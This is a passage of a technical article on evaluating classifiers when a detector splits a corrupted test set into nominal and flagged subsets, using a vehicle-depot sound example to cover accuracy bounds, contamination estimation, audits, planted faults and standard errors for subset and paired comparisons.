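The same reasoning applies to comparisons between classifiers. One classifier's lead over another on the same nominal subset is certain to hold on the clean inputs only if it is larger than ε. Otherwise the lead could come entirely from the corrupted inputs. On the depot's earlier test set, classifier A led B by almost 5 points on the nominal subset, but 7.3% of that subset crackled, so the bounds couldn't have confirmed that A was better on clean sound, although it was. In the footstep study, GEM-MED's 4.2-point lead over ROD-0.2 with all four sensors is certain to hold on clean segments only if less than 4.2% of the nominal subset was corrupted.

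All these bounds concern inputs that the fault didn't affect. The depot may instead want to know how accurate C would have been on all 10,000 vehicles if the cable had never come loose. If the fault was unrelated to how easy a vehicle was to classify, the depot can use C's accuracy on the good recordings for this too. Horowitz and Manski call this case contaminated sampling. In the more general case, corrupted sampling, the fault may affect some kinds of vehicle more than others. For instance, heavy trucks may shake the gate and loosen the cable, leaving too few heavy trucks among the good recordings. The bounds are then whole-set accuracy plus or minus π, or 78.3% to 98.3% for C.

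### Why the flagged share doesn't reveal π

The worst-case bounds require a limit on the corrupted share, but an evaluator sees only the flagged share, r. Solving the formula for r gives

π = (r − α) / (d − α)

With r = 12.5% and α = 5%, π is 7.9% if the detector catches every fault, 10% if it catches 80%, 16.7% if it catches half, and 50% if it catches a fifth. The first value is the minimum, (r − α)/(1 − α), the same bound that applied to the footstep recordings.

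*Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) proves an equivalent bound for any detector. The bound holds at every threshold, so an evaluator can try several thresholds and look for the highest minimum. Suppose flagging more recordings raises the depot's detection rate as follows. The last column allows for sampling error by assuming r may be one point lower than measured and α one point higher.

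| α | d | r | Minimum π | Minimum π, allowing for error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 5.9% | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 80% | 12.5% | 7.9% | 5.9% |
| 20% | 95% | 27.5% | 9.4% | 7.0% |
| 50% | 99% | 54.9% | 9.8% | 5.9% |

With perfect measurements, the loosest filter comes closest to the true 10%, but sampling error moves the best threshold to somewhere in the middle. The margins must cover all the thresholds tried, or picking the highest result will overstate π. The bound also counts every excess flag as corruption, so it can be too high if good recordings have drifted, as in the wet autumn described earlier.

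Without further assumptions, π has no comparable upper bound. Blanchard and colleagues prove that, unless the number of possible inputs is finite, no useful upper limit on π can hold for every distribution of good and bad inputs. Corrupted inputs can be arbitrarily hard to distinguish from good ones. Even with unlimited data, an evaluator could relabel some good recordings as corrupted ones that happen to sound perfect, and the new labels would fit the data just as well. The data can determine only the smallest π that explains them.

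### Estimating π from the scores

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, need an upper limit on π and use it to control the detection rate. Their corrupted inputs are "aliens", which belong to classes missing from the training data. If F gives the share of anomaly scores at or below a value s, then

F_test(s) = (1 − π)·F_nominal(s) + π·F_corrupted(s)

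The evaluator can estimate F_test from the test set and F_nominal from clean data. Given π, the evaluator can then solve for F_corrupted, which gives the detection rate at every threshold. At the depot's threshold, the detection rate is d = (r − (1 − π)·α)/π, or 80% for π = 10%. An evaluator who assumed that π was 12% would get 67.5%.

Liu and colleagues choose the threshold that reaches a target detection rate, such as 95%. An overestimate of π makes detection look worse than it is, so the method sets a lower threshold, which keeps the guarantee but adds false alarms. When they overestimated π by one percentage point or less, the detection rate rose by 1 to 5 points and the false-alarm rate by 1 to 34 points.

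The guarantee also requires a lot of data. Their formula puts the detection rate within 28 percentage points of the target, with 95% confidence, when π = 10% and the clean and mixed sets each have 10,000 inputs. Getting within 5 points would take about 315,000 inputs in each set, although they found the formula fairly loose in practice.

When no limit on π is available, an evaluator can try to estimate π, which is called mixture proportion estimation. In an extended version, *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (2022), Liu and colleagues compare nine estimators. One of them, C-ROC, trains a classifier to tell clean data from the test set and then takes the highest minimum over all thresholds, much like the search in the table above. It tended to underestimate π in simulations. Four estimators based on kernels, which measure similarity between inputs, severely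 overestimated π when π and the sample were both small. Liu and colleagues advise computing three of the nine estimates, then using their own method if the three agree and C-ROC if they do not. Their method resamples the data to judge how much mismatch chance alone would produce.

Most such methods assume irreducibility, meaning that the corrupted distribution can't be written as a mixture that includes the nominal one. At the depot, this assumption fails if some loose-cable recordings sound just like good ones, and the estimate then includes those among the good recordings. This does little harm if the cable left no trace in them, but it matters more if the trace is too subtle for the detector and still causes classifier errors.

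*Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori, 2026) replaces irreducibility with the assumption that two measurements are independent within one of the groups. In crackling recordings, for example, the strength of the hiss depends on the cable and the strength of the rumble on the vehicle, so the two may well be independent. The method in effect subtracts clean recordings from the test set until the two measurements are independent in what is left. The amount subtracted gives the nominal share, and the rest is π.

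This works best if both measurements differ on average between good and crackling recordings. Sometimes two values of π fit, and the evaluator needs another pair of measurements to choose between them. The evaluator can check the independence assumption on the unlabelled data with a test from Hirose and colleagues, whereas irreducibility is generally hard to verify.

### Corruption left in the nominal subset

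An evaluator can also look for corruption in the nominal subset. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (Magnani, Sesia and Solari, 2023) gives a lower confidence bound on the number of outliers in any part of a test set, even one chosen after seeing the data. Roughly, the method finds the largest group of inputs in that part that could plausibly all be good and counts the rest as outliers.

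The distribution of conformal p-values among accepted recordings can reveal corruption that no single score would. Good recordings that pass the depot's filter should have p-values spread evenly between 5% and 100%. If the 200 crackling recordings have p-values bunched just above 5%, the group looks suspicious even though the filter accepted each one.

However, this is also a lower bound. A high value can show that the filter left many faults behind, but a value of zero doesn't show that the nominal subset is clean, and the worst-case bounds need an upper limit on ε. Liu and colleagues suggest getting a limit on π from domain knowledge, earlier data or inspection of a sample, and inspection also works for ε. If the clerk listens to 200 randomly chosen accepted recordings and hears no crackle, the depot can be 95% confident that ε is below 1.5%. If five crackle, the limit is about 5%, and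 C's accuracy on the clean recordings in the nominal subset is between 90.7% and 96.0%, before allowing for sampling error in its score.

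## Checking the split against known corruption

A contaminated test set doesn't show how many faults the detector missed. To find out, an evaluator can have people inspect a sample of the inputs, or add faults to clean inputs and count how many the detector flags.

### Inspecting a sample of each subset

In an audit, people inspect randomly chosen inputs from both subsets and note which are corrupted. The clerk at the depot should listen without knowing which recordings the detector flagged, because someone who knows a recording was flagged can easily imagine a faint crackle in it.

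The audit estimates ε, the corrupted share of the nominal subset, and φ, the nominal share of the flagged subset. The evaluator already knows the flagged share, r, so the other quantities follow:

- π = (1 − r)·ε + r·(1 − φ)
- d = r·(1 − φ) / π
- α = r·φ / (1 − π)

For the depot's 10,000 recordings, r is 12.5%, ε is 2.3% and φ is 36%. These give a contamination share of 10%, a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The false-alarm rate also shows whether the calibrated threshold worked as intended on this test set.

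Detecting a smaller corrupted share requires inspecting more inputs. If a share ε of the nominal subset is corrupted, the chance that n random inputs from it include no corruption is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is about 5% when ε is 3/n. So if the clerk listens to 300 random accepted recordings and hears no crackle, the depot can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the nominal subset is corrupted.

Finding no corruption in a sample of accepted recordings may be enough to trust the accuracy on the nominal subset, but it is much weaker evidence that the detector catches most corrupted recordings. Suppose the detector flags 575 of 10,000 recordings, 80 of which crackle, and the clerk listens to 300 of the others and hears no crackle. At 95% confidence, up to 94 of the 9,425 accepted recordings could still crackle, so the detection rate could be as low as 46%.

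In the running example, a sample of 300 accepted recordings would include about seven with crackle. The corrupted share of the accepted subset could then be from about 1% to 5%, and the detection rate from about 66% to 91%. Listening to 1,200 accepted recordings would narrow the range for the detection rate to about 74% to 86%. The flagged subset needs less checking, because a sample of 300 adds only about 1.5 points of uncertainty in either direction.

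### The audit of GONG's solar images

The Global Oscillation Network Group (GONG) runs six observatories that photograph the Sun around the clock. Faulty calibration, instrument failures and processing errors spoil some of the images. In *Anomaly Detection for GONG Doppler Imagery Using a Binary Classification Neural Network*, Creelman, Jain and colleagues (2024) trained a network to filter these out. They trained it on hand-sorted good and bad images, but the audit works the same way for a detector trained only on good ones. They drew 3,250 images at random from storage, discarded one unreadable file and inspected the rest by hand.

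| | Normal | Anomalous |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 3,212 | 10 |
| Flagged | 2 | 25 |

The network caught 25 of 35 anomalies, a detection rate of 71.4%, and wrongly flagged 2 of 3,214 normal images, a false-alarm rate of 0.06%. It classified 99.6% of the images correctly, but a filter that accepted every image would have achieved 98.9%. Because the detection rate is based on only 35 anomalies, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 54% to 85%.

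A mediocre detection rate does little harm to the accepted images when corruption is rare. Here, anomalies made up 1.1% of the sample and 0.3% of the accepted images, so by the worst-case bounds they could shift a classifier's accuracy on the accepted images by only about 0.3 points.

Creelman and colleagues also inspected 617 images that an older filter had rejected for exceeding a fixed signal level, and found that 565 were good. Most of these rejections were therefore mistakes, but the inspection doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody checked the images the filter had accepted. They compare the old filter's 8.4% accuracy on the rejected images with the new network's 98.9%. This comparison is lopsided because the old filter had rejected every image in the set, so it was wrong about all the good ones.

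The new network detected 47 of the 52 anomalies in this second set (90%), compared with 71% in the random sample. This is probably because anomalies strong enough for the old filter to flag are also easier for the new one to detect. Auditing only the most suspicious inputs would therefore overstate the detection rate.

### Planting faults

The depot could test the detector on planted corruption by taking 1,000 clean recordings that were not used to build or calibrate it and mixing crackle into a copy of each. The detector then scores both versions at its usual threshold. The share of clean recordings it flags estimates α, and the share of crackling copies it flags estimates d.

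The evaluator can also run the classifier on both versions. Any difference in accuracy comes from the crackle, because the vehicles are the same. Comparing the classifier's accuracy on accepted and flagged recordings of each kind shows whether the filter tends to accept recordings that are easy to classify.

The test needs plenty of clean inputs as well as faulty ones. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a monitor for particle-physics equipment that caught 53.9% of 2,720 planted faults and raised no false alarms on 80 clean controls. With so few controls, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.7%.

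ImageNet-C, the best-known image dataset with planted corruption, consists of damaged copies of ImageNet photographs. It has 15 standard corruption types, each at five severities. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) groups the types into noise, blur, weather and digital distortions.

In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) applied corruptions of this kind to everyday photographs from the COCO dataset. Their own detector, the degradation manifold, learns to group images by type of damage and measures how far a new image lies from the average clean one. They report the share of corrupted images each method misses at a 5% false-alarm rate, which the table shows as detection rates.

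| Detector | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degradation manifold | 74% | 79% | 91% |
| GRAM | 16% | 36% | 54% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 20% | 30% | 43% |
| Nearest neighbours | 17% | 27% | 34% |
| Model confidence | 10% | 21% | 47% |

The manifold has a big advantage because it was trained on images with blur, noise and compression, though not in exactly the same forms. The other methods had no such training and missed at least 80% of the mildest corruption. An evaluator who doesn't know what fault to expect should plan for miss rates closer to theirs.

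Averages across faults also hide large differences. These are the manifold's AUROCs, in percent, for telling clean images from corrupted ones:

| Corruption | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Fog | 98.7 | 99.0 | 99.2 |
| Spatter | 55.0 | 87.0 | 99.9 |
| Brightness | 54.7 | 89.5 | 98.6 |
| Elastic warping | 92.7 | 90.8 | 89.0 |

A slight change in brightness is nearly invisible to the detector, and warping gets a little harder to detect as it gets worse.

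Scores from a classifier's own outputs also do poorly at detecting planted faults. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (Chau, Zargarbashi et al., 2026) tested several such scores on CIFAR-10-C, and the best averaged an AUROC of about 69% over all 75 combinations of fault and severity. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (Abeywickrama, Eldele et al., 2026) added noise to sensor recordings of human activity. As the noise grew, the AUROC of a score based on distance from familiar signal patterns rose from 86.4% to 99.2%, while that of classifier confidence stayed near chance.

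The faults that are hardest to detect are often the least harmful. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) reports that one image classifier, tested on 1,000 ImageNet photographs under the 15 standard corruptions, was right on 75.3% of images with the mildest brightness change but only 7.0% of those with severe impulse noise. Becker and colleagues' detector found severe impulse noise almost perfectly. Across 120 combinations of fault and severity, they also found a rank correlation of 0.85 between detectability and the loss of performance in an object-finding network.

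As with the depot's faint crackle, the corruption that the detector misses therefore tends to do less damage, so accuracy on the flagged subset understates how well the classifier handles the fault in general.

### What planted faults can't show

A detection rate measured on planted faults may not hold for other kinds of fault, or for the same kinds in different proportions. *ARGUS* warns, about its own results, that real equipment fails in ways nobody has modelled. Proportions affected the result in *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (2026), where the system raised an alarm for 80.0% of all planted faults, but for 72.6% when each of the five fault types counted equally.

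The detection rate also depends on the mix of severities. If the depot's detector catches 95% of loud crackle and 35% of faint crackle, its detection rate is 80% when three-quarters of the crackle is loud and 65% when half of it is. Stating the severity level isn't enough, because levels aren't comparable between faults. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) added six sensor and transmission faults to four standard corruptions and tried to match their severities, but at level 5 the new faults were often harsher. Very severe faults can also make a test too easy for the detector and impossible for the classifier. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out ImageNet-C's highest severity because corruption at that level often hides the object.

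Planted faults can be a good guide to which classifier copes better. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compared models that label every part of a street scene, and found a very strong correlation between their scores on planted corruption and on real adverse conditions. *DataTrace* (2026) had three language models trace the causes of data-processing failures, and their order was the same for planted and real faults. But the best model scored 43% on the planted faults and 70% on the real ones, and the two sets had no overlap in their types of fault. (With three models and ten real incidents, the matching order is weak evidence.)

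The filter needs an actual detection rate, though, and rates measured on planted corruption carry over less well to real corruption. Becker and colleagues' detector separated images with planted fog from clean ones with an AUROC of about 99%. On real dense fog, its AUROC was 77% in one driving dataset and 91% in another, and on real light snow it was 51%, close to chance. Adding artificial weather to its training raised all three real-weather figures. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) similarly found that detection rates on a simulated industrial process didn't hold on a real plant, although detectors that did relatively well on one tended to do so on the other.

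Planted faults can differ from real ones in kind as well as in strength. In *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers* (2026), a classifier trained only on artificial defects in plastic crates had an AUROC of 70% on real defects. Adding 10% of the real defects to the training set raised this to 88%.

The depot can make its test more realistic by copying crackle from faulty recordings that the clerk found in the audit. It should use recordings from both subsets, because the flagged subset contains only crackle that the detector can already catch.

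### Recovering the two accuracies

Once the evaluator knows what each subset contains, two equations link the subset accuracies to a₀ and a₁, the accuracies on nominal and corrupted inputs:

- nominal-subset accuracy = (1 − ε)·a₀ + ε·a₁
- flagged-subset accuracy = φ·a₀ + (1 − φ)·a₁

Let g be the gap between the two subset accuracies, divided by (1 − ε − φ). The solution is:

- a₀ = nominal-subset accuracy + ε·g
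- a₁ = flagged-subset accuracy − φ·g

In the first version of the running example, where the filter's choices were unrelated to difficulty, classifier C scored 91.2% on the nominal subset and 68.3% on the flagged subset. Dividing the 22.8-point gap by 0.617 gives g = 37 points. So a₀ is 91.2% + 0.8 = 92% and a₁ is 68.3% − 13.3 = 55%, both of which are correct.

In the second version, where the filter favoured easy recordings, C scored 92.5% and 58.8% on the two subsets. The same calculation gives 93.8% and 39.2% instead of the correct 92% and 55%, because the equations assume that the filter is unrelated to difficulty. A bigger audit of the subsets wouldn't help, because the calculation already used their exact contents.

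Correcting for a₀ makes the estimate less accurate here. The uncorrected 92.5% is 0.5 points too high, and the corrected figure is 1.8 points too high.

Under the same assumption, a₁ doesn't require an audit at all. Combining the equations gives

a₁ = (r·flagged-subset accuracy − α·whole-set accuracy) / (r − α)

which contains neither π nor d. For the first version this is (0.125 × 68.3% − 0.05 × 88.3%) / 0.075, or 55%. However, the result depends heavily on α. If the false-alarm rate was really 6%, using 6% instead of 5% would change the answer from 55% to 50%, and with 200 calibration recordings an error of one point is quite likely.

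The full correction is just as sensitive to small errors when most flagged inputs are good. If only 1% of recordings crackle, 1 − ε − φ is about 0.14, and a one-point error in the flagged-subset accuracy changes a₁ by about seven points.

### Scoring the classifier on the audited inputs

A more reliable method is to score the classifier on the inputs that people have inspected. The evaluator then knows which are corrupted and whether the classifier got each one right, without assuming anything about the filter.

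Suppose the clerk listens to 300 recordings from each subset. Each accepted recording represents about 29 recordings (8,750/300), but each flagged one represents about four (1,250/300), so they need different weights. In the second version, C's weighted accuracy would be 92% on good recordings and 55% on crackling ones, apart from sampling error. Pooling the 600 without weights would give about 88% and 50%, because hard recordings from the flagged subset would count too much.

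Sampling error, however, would give C's accuracy on good recordings a margin of about 3 points, much more than the half-point error in the uncorrected figure. The evaluator can get a more precise estimate by using the labels to identify C's wrong answers, then checking which of those recordings are good. C is wrong on 656 accepted and 514 flagged recordings. If the clerk listened to all 1,170, he would find that 720 are good. The audit estimate is about 9,000 good recordings in total, so a₀ is 1 − 720/9,000, or 92%. An error of 100 in that estimate would change a₀ by only 0.1 points. However, each new classifier makes some new errors that have to be checked.

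If the clerk has time to listen to a large enough sample, the depot doesn't need a detector. A random sample of 1,000 recordings from the whole set would include about 900 good ones, enough to estimate a₀ to within about 2 points. For the earlier set of 2,000 recordings, the clerk could listen to five seconds of each in under three hours and mark every crackle.

A detector is more useful when inspection is slow or faults are rare. If 1% of recordings crackle, a random sample of 1,000 contains about ten that do, too few to estimate a₁ well. Of the 575 flagged recordings, 80 crackle, so the clerk would find crackle about 14 times as often by inspecting those. The audit still needs to include some accepted recordings, because those whose crackle the detector missed may be easier to classify.

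### Reporting how well the detector works

The detector's performance is best given as a false-alarm rate and a detection rate. Many papers use the F1 score instead, which combines the detection rate (also called recall) with precision, the share of flagged inputs that are corrupted (1 − φ):

F1 = 2·precision·d / (precision + d)

Since φ changes with π, so do precision and F1. For the depot's detector, with α at 5% and d at 80% throughout:

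| Contamination share | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 0.24 |
| 10% | 64% | 0.71 |
| 30% | 87% | 0.83 |
| 50% | 94% | 0.86 |

A planted test with one corrupted copy for each clean recording has a contamination share of 50%. Reporting the detector's F1 of 0.86 on this test would give a very misleading picture of its performance on a test set with 1% crackle.

Average precision, which averages precision over all the detection rates a detector can reach, has the same problem. *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes that a random ranking has an average precision equal to the share of anomalies in the test set, so 0.5 could be excellent or no better than chance, depending on that share.

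In *Anomaly Detection*, Fourure, Javaid and colleagues (2021) show how much evaluation choices can change a detector's scores. On a dataset of heart arrhythmias, they moved anomalies from the training data into the test set, cut the number of normal test inputs, and then chose the threshold that gave the best F1. With the same type of detector, F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.89 and average precision from 0.48 to 0.92, while AUROC stayed at about 0.80.

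Papers sometimes choose F1 because plain accuracy can be misleading when anomalies are rare. *How to spot outliers* (2026) does so for planted anomalies that make up 1–3% of its data. It also reports recall (d) and specificity (1 − α), which readers can use to work out the precision for any contamination share.

Fourure and colleagues recommend AUROC, which doesn't depend on π. But it averages over all thresholds, and a filter uses only one. On Becker and colleagues' most severe corruption, nearest neighbours had a slightly higher AUROC than model confidence (78.9% against 77.7%), but at a 5% false-alarm rate, nearest neighbours caught 34% of the corrupted images and confidence caught 47%.

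## Standard errors for the subsets and for comparisons

Classifier C's accuracy of 91.2% on the nominal subset comes from one batch of 10,000 recordings, and another batch from the same gate would give a slightly different figure. The standard error is the standard deviation of the accuracy across many such batches. With large samples, the range within 1.96 standard errors of the measured accuracy is a 95% confidence interval. About 95% of intervals computed this way contain the long-run average of the measured accuracy.

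### What a repeat would change

A repeat of the evaluation could use new test recordings, a newly trained classifier or a newly set threshold, and each adds its own error. Which ones to count depends on the claim. If the depot has bought C and will use it as it is, the training run is fixed and adds no error. The footstep study compared training methods, so random variation in training does count there.

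NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models, between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. C always gives the same answer to the same recording, so its benchmark accuracy has a standard error of zero. But the depot cares about next month's vehicles, so it needs generalized accuracy, which has wider intervals.

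Rerunning a model on the same test set can't measure that wider error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the total variance into data variance, from the choice of questions, and prediction variance, from the model's changing answers. Training seeds can add to prediction variance. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, and both always repeat their answers. Their scores would be the same on every rerun, but a new set of 100 questions would typically move each score by about five points.

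### The two subsets and the whole set

If the recordings are independent, the standard error of an accuracy a on n of them is

SE = √(a·(1 − a)/n)

For C, this gives a standard error of 0.3 percentage points on the 8,750 accepted recordings and 1.3 on the 1,250 flagged ones. Standard errors for differences require more care, because some of these accuracies are measured on some of the same recordings.

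| Quantity | Standard error | Result for C |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal-subset accuracy, N | √(N·(1 − N)/8,750) | 91.2 ± 0.3 |
| Flagged-subset accuracy, F | √(F·(1 − F)/1,250) | 68.3 ± 1.3 |
| Whole-set accuracy, W | √(W·(1 − W)/10,000) | 88.3 ± 0.3 |
| N − F | √(SE(N)² + SE(F)²) | 22.8 ± 1.4 |
| N − W | r·SE(N − F) | 2.9 ± 0.2 |

The two subsets share no recordings, so the squared standard error of the gap in accuracy is the sum of their squared standard errors. Nearly all of it comes from the flagged subset because that subset is much smaller.

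The nominal subset lies inside the whole set, so N and W tend to rise and fall together. By the observed-subset identity, N − W equals r·(N − F), where r is the flagged share. If r is held fixed, the standard error of N − W is r times that of N − F, or 0.17 points. Treating the two published accuracies as independent would give 0.4 points, more than twice the correct value. Letting r vary between batches raises the standard error only to 0.18.

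The corrected accuracies from the audit are less precise than the raw ones because the correction magnifies errors in F. C's estimated 55% on crackling recordings has a standard error of 2.1 points even if the evaluator knows the contents of both subsets exactly. If the evaluator estimates those contents by auditing 300 recordings in each subset, the standard error is about 2.7 points.

### Error from the threshold

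These figures don't account for error in the threshold. With 200 calibration recordings, the realised false-alarm rate has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points around 5%. The table shows what C would score at false-alarm rates of 3.5% and 6.5%, one standard deviation either side, if the filter's choices are unrelated to difficulty and the detection rate stays at 80%.

| Realised false-alarm rate | Nominal subset | Flagged subset |
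|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 91.2% | 65.5% |
| 5.0% | 91.2% | 68.3% |
| 6.5% | 91.1% | 70.6% |

Accuracy on the nominal subset barely changes, since a few more or fewer good recordings make little difference among 8,750. But accuracy on the flagged subset moves by about 2.6 points, twice its sampling error, and combining the two gives a standard error of about 2.9. In practice a lower threshold also catches a little more crackle, which offsets some of the change. The standard error has to include variation in the threshold if the claim is about filtering at a 5% false-alarm rate in general, but not if it is only about this detector at this threshold.

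More test recordings wouldn't reduce the threshold error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, finds the same problem in tests where one language model grades another. The choice of grader affects every item, so adding items doesn't reduce the error it causes. In two applications, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than ones that accounted for such choices. With more items, the usual 95% intervals narrowed without getting closer to the right value, so they became less reliable.

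An evaluator chooses a detector deliberately, much like a grader. Messing treats such choices as fixed and, when the evaluator doesn't average over them, recommends reporting how much the result changes under other choices. For the depot, that means running a second detector and showing both results.

### Recordings that come in groups

The binomial formula assumes that the recordings are independent. At the depot, the same truck may pass ten times a week, and if C misclassifies it on Monday, it will probably do so again on Tuesday. A loose cable also spoils a whole afternoon of recordings.

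Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for such data. For each group g, such as all recordings from one day, let R_g be the number of right answers minus the number expected at the overall accuracy. Then, in a form equivalent to Miller's for large samples,

clustered SE = √(Σ R_g²) / n

If errors are scattered at random, the surpluses and shortfalls within each group mostly cancel, and the standard error is close to the binomial one. If the classifier gets whole groups right or wrong together, the R_g are large and so is the standard error. The groups must be independent of one another.

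For planning, or for reading a paper that gives only totals, the design effect is handier. With groups of equal size m,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)·ICC

and the standard error is the binomial one times the square root of this. ICC, the intraclass correlation, is 0 if results within a group are no more alike than results from different groups, and 1 if every group is entirely right or entirely wrong. Even a low value matters when groups are large. Suppose C's 1,250 flagged recordings came from 50 days, 25 on each, with an ICC of 0.05. The design effect is 2.2, and the standard error rises from 1.3 to 2.0 points.

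Miller reports how much clustering increased the standard errors of Anthropic models' scores on three tests. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has each maths question in several languages. The last column gives the ICC implied by each increase, assuming that all groups within a test are the same size.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered SE ÷ ordinary SE | Implied ICC |
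|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

DROP and RACE-H are the same general kind of test, but their ICCs differ widely, so an evaluator should compute the clustered standard error from the data wherever possible instead of using an ICC from elsewhere.

### Reading the footstep study's margins

Each of the 100 test subjects in the footstep study supplied 24 overlapping segments. GEM-MED classified 76.8% of the whole test set correctly. If the 2,400 segments were independent, the standard error would be 0.9 points. If each subject's segments were classified either all correctly or all incorrectly, there would be only 100 independent results, and the standard error would be 4.2 points. At the ICCs implied for MGSM and DROP, it would be 2.4 and 3.2 points, respectively. The published figure for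 GEM-MED is 2.5 points, so the choice of test subjects could account for all of it.

Kernel SVM's whole-set accuracy is 70.8 ± 8.8, and its margin exceeds both of the same two limits, which are 0.9 and 4.5 points here. Test sampling alone would produce a margin that large only if the test set contained about 27 independent units, far fewer than the 68 runs that the laboratory recorded. The published margins therefore probably include variation between training draws, which would also explain why they differ so much between methods tested on the same data. Kernel SVM's accuracy, for example, may depend heavily on how many faulty training segments a draw includes.

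Xie and colleagues label the figures "mean ± standard error", but they don't say how many draws they averaged or what varied between them. (The only number of runs they mention, 50, is for the simulation.) The label is also doubtful. A standard error over several draws is the standard deviation between draws divided by the square root of their number. On sensor 3, kernel SVM scores 60.5 ± 14.2 on the nominal subset. If its accuracy stayed between 40% and 80% on every draw, a standard error that large would be possible only with two draws or fewer. The researchers probably made more draws than that and reported the standard deviation between them.

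If so, the ± values overstate the uncertainty in the averages, but dividing them by the square root of the number of draws would understate it. Every draw takes its 100 test subjects from the same 150, so two test sets share about 67 subjects on average. A thousand draws would give a precise average for these 150 people but wouldn't show how well the methods work on others.

In its author checklist, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS asks authors to state what source of variation an error bar captures (for instance, the train/test split or the initialization), how they calculated it, and whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) reproduces this checklist.

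### Comparing two classifiers

Suppose the depot's previous classifier was right on 7,906 of the 8,750 accepted recordings, or 90.4%, compared with 91.2% for C. The 95% intervals, 89.7–91.0% and 90.6–91.8%, overlap, so a reader could easily conclude that the test can't show which classifier is more accurate.

That conclusion has two faults. Requiring that the intervals not overlap is too strict a test, even for independent samples. Two intervals of equal width just touch when the accuracies are 3.9 standard errors apart, but a difference of 2.8 is significant at the usual 5% level. More importantly, both classifiers were tested on the same recordings, and a faint truck is hard for both, so much of the chance variation in the batch affects them equally and cancels out of the difference.

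A paired comparison uses only the recordings on which they disagree. If b recordings are right for C alone and c for its predecessor alone, then

lead = (b − c)/n

SE of lead = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With b = 235 and c = 165, the lead is 0.80 points with a standard error of 0.23, and the 95% interval runs from 0.35 to 1.25. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 0.44 and an interval that just includes zero. To see whether C's lead differs on the flagged recordings, the evaluator can compute the paired lead in each subset and add the two variances to get the variance of the difference.

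Wang calculates how much pairing helps on HumanEval, which has 164 coding problems. For two models that score near 50%, pairing reduces the standard error of the difference from 6 points to 4, and the smallest significant difference from 11 points to 8. Across many language-model tests, Wang finds that the paired standard error of the difference is usually close to one model's own standard error. A reader who has only published totals can use one model's standard error as a rough guide, at least for language models.

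With the correlation between the two classifiers' scores, a reader can do better. Miller gives the formula

SE of lead = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2·SE_A·SE_B·correlation)

The footstep study doesn't report correlations. Taking its ± values as true standard errors, these are the possible errors for GEM-MED's lead over ROD-0.2 with all four sensors:

| Correlation | Nominal subset (lead 4.2) | Whole set (lead 2.0) |
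|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 7.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 6.1 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 5.1 |

On the nominal subset, the lead is significant if the correlation is 0.8 but not if it is 0.5. On the whole set, the lead isn't significant at any correlation, because even a perfect correlation leaves a standard error of 4.4 points. The published tables don't show whether the ± values are standard deviations between draws. If they are, the true standard errors are smaller and both leads are more convincing.

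Paired comparisons on grouped data still need clustering. The evaluator scores each recording +1 if only C is right, −1 if only the other classifier is right, and 0 otherwise, then applies the clustered formula to those scores, with R_g measured from the average score. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons, in which every method is decades old. Pairing doesn't always reduce the standard error. If two classifiers tend to fail on different recordings, as A and B do when one handles crackle and the other clean sound, the correlation can be negative. The paired standard error is then larger than the unpaired one, but it is the correct one.

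### When the flagged subset is small

A filter on a small or fairly clean test set may flag very few inputs. In the random sample of GONG's solar images, it flagged 27. The usual interval, accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable for so few inputs. If a classifier is right on 19 of 20 flagged recordings, the interval runs from 85% to 105%. If it is right on all 20, the standard error is zero and the interval contains only 100%, which wrongly implies that the classifier could never misclassify a flagged recording.

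In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of tests with known accuracies to see how often different intervals contained them. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the usual 95% interval for large samples, but with 100 questions that interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often. A bootstrap, which estimates error by resampling the data, also gave intervals that were too narrow. They recommend either of two replacements.

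The Wilson interval, for an accuracy a on n inputs with z = 1.96, is

(a + z²/(2n) ± z·√(a·(1 − a)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

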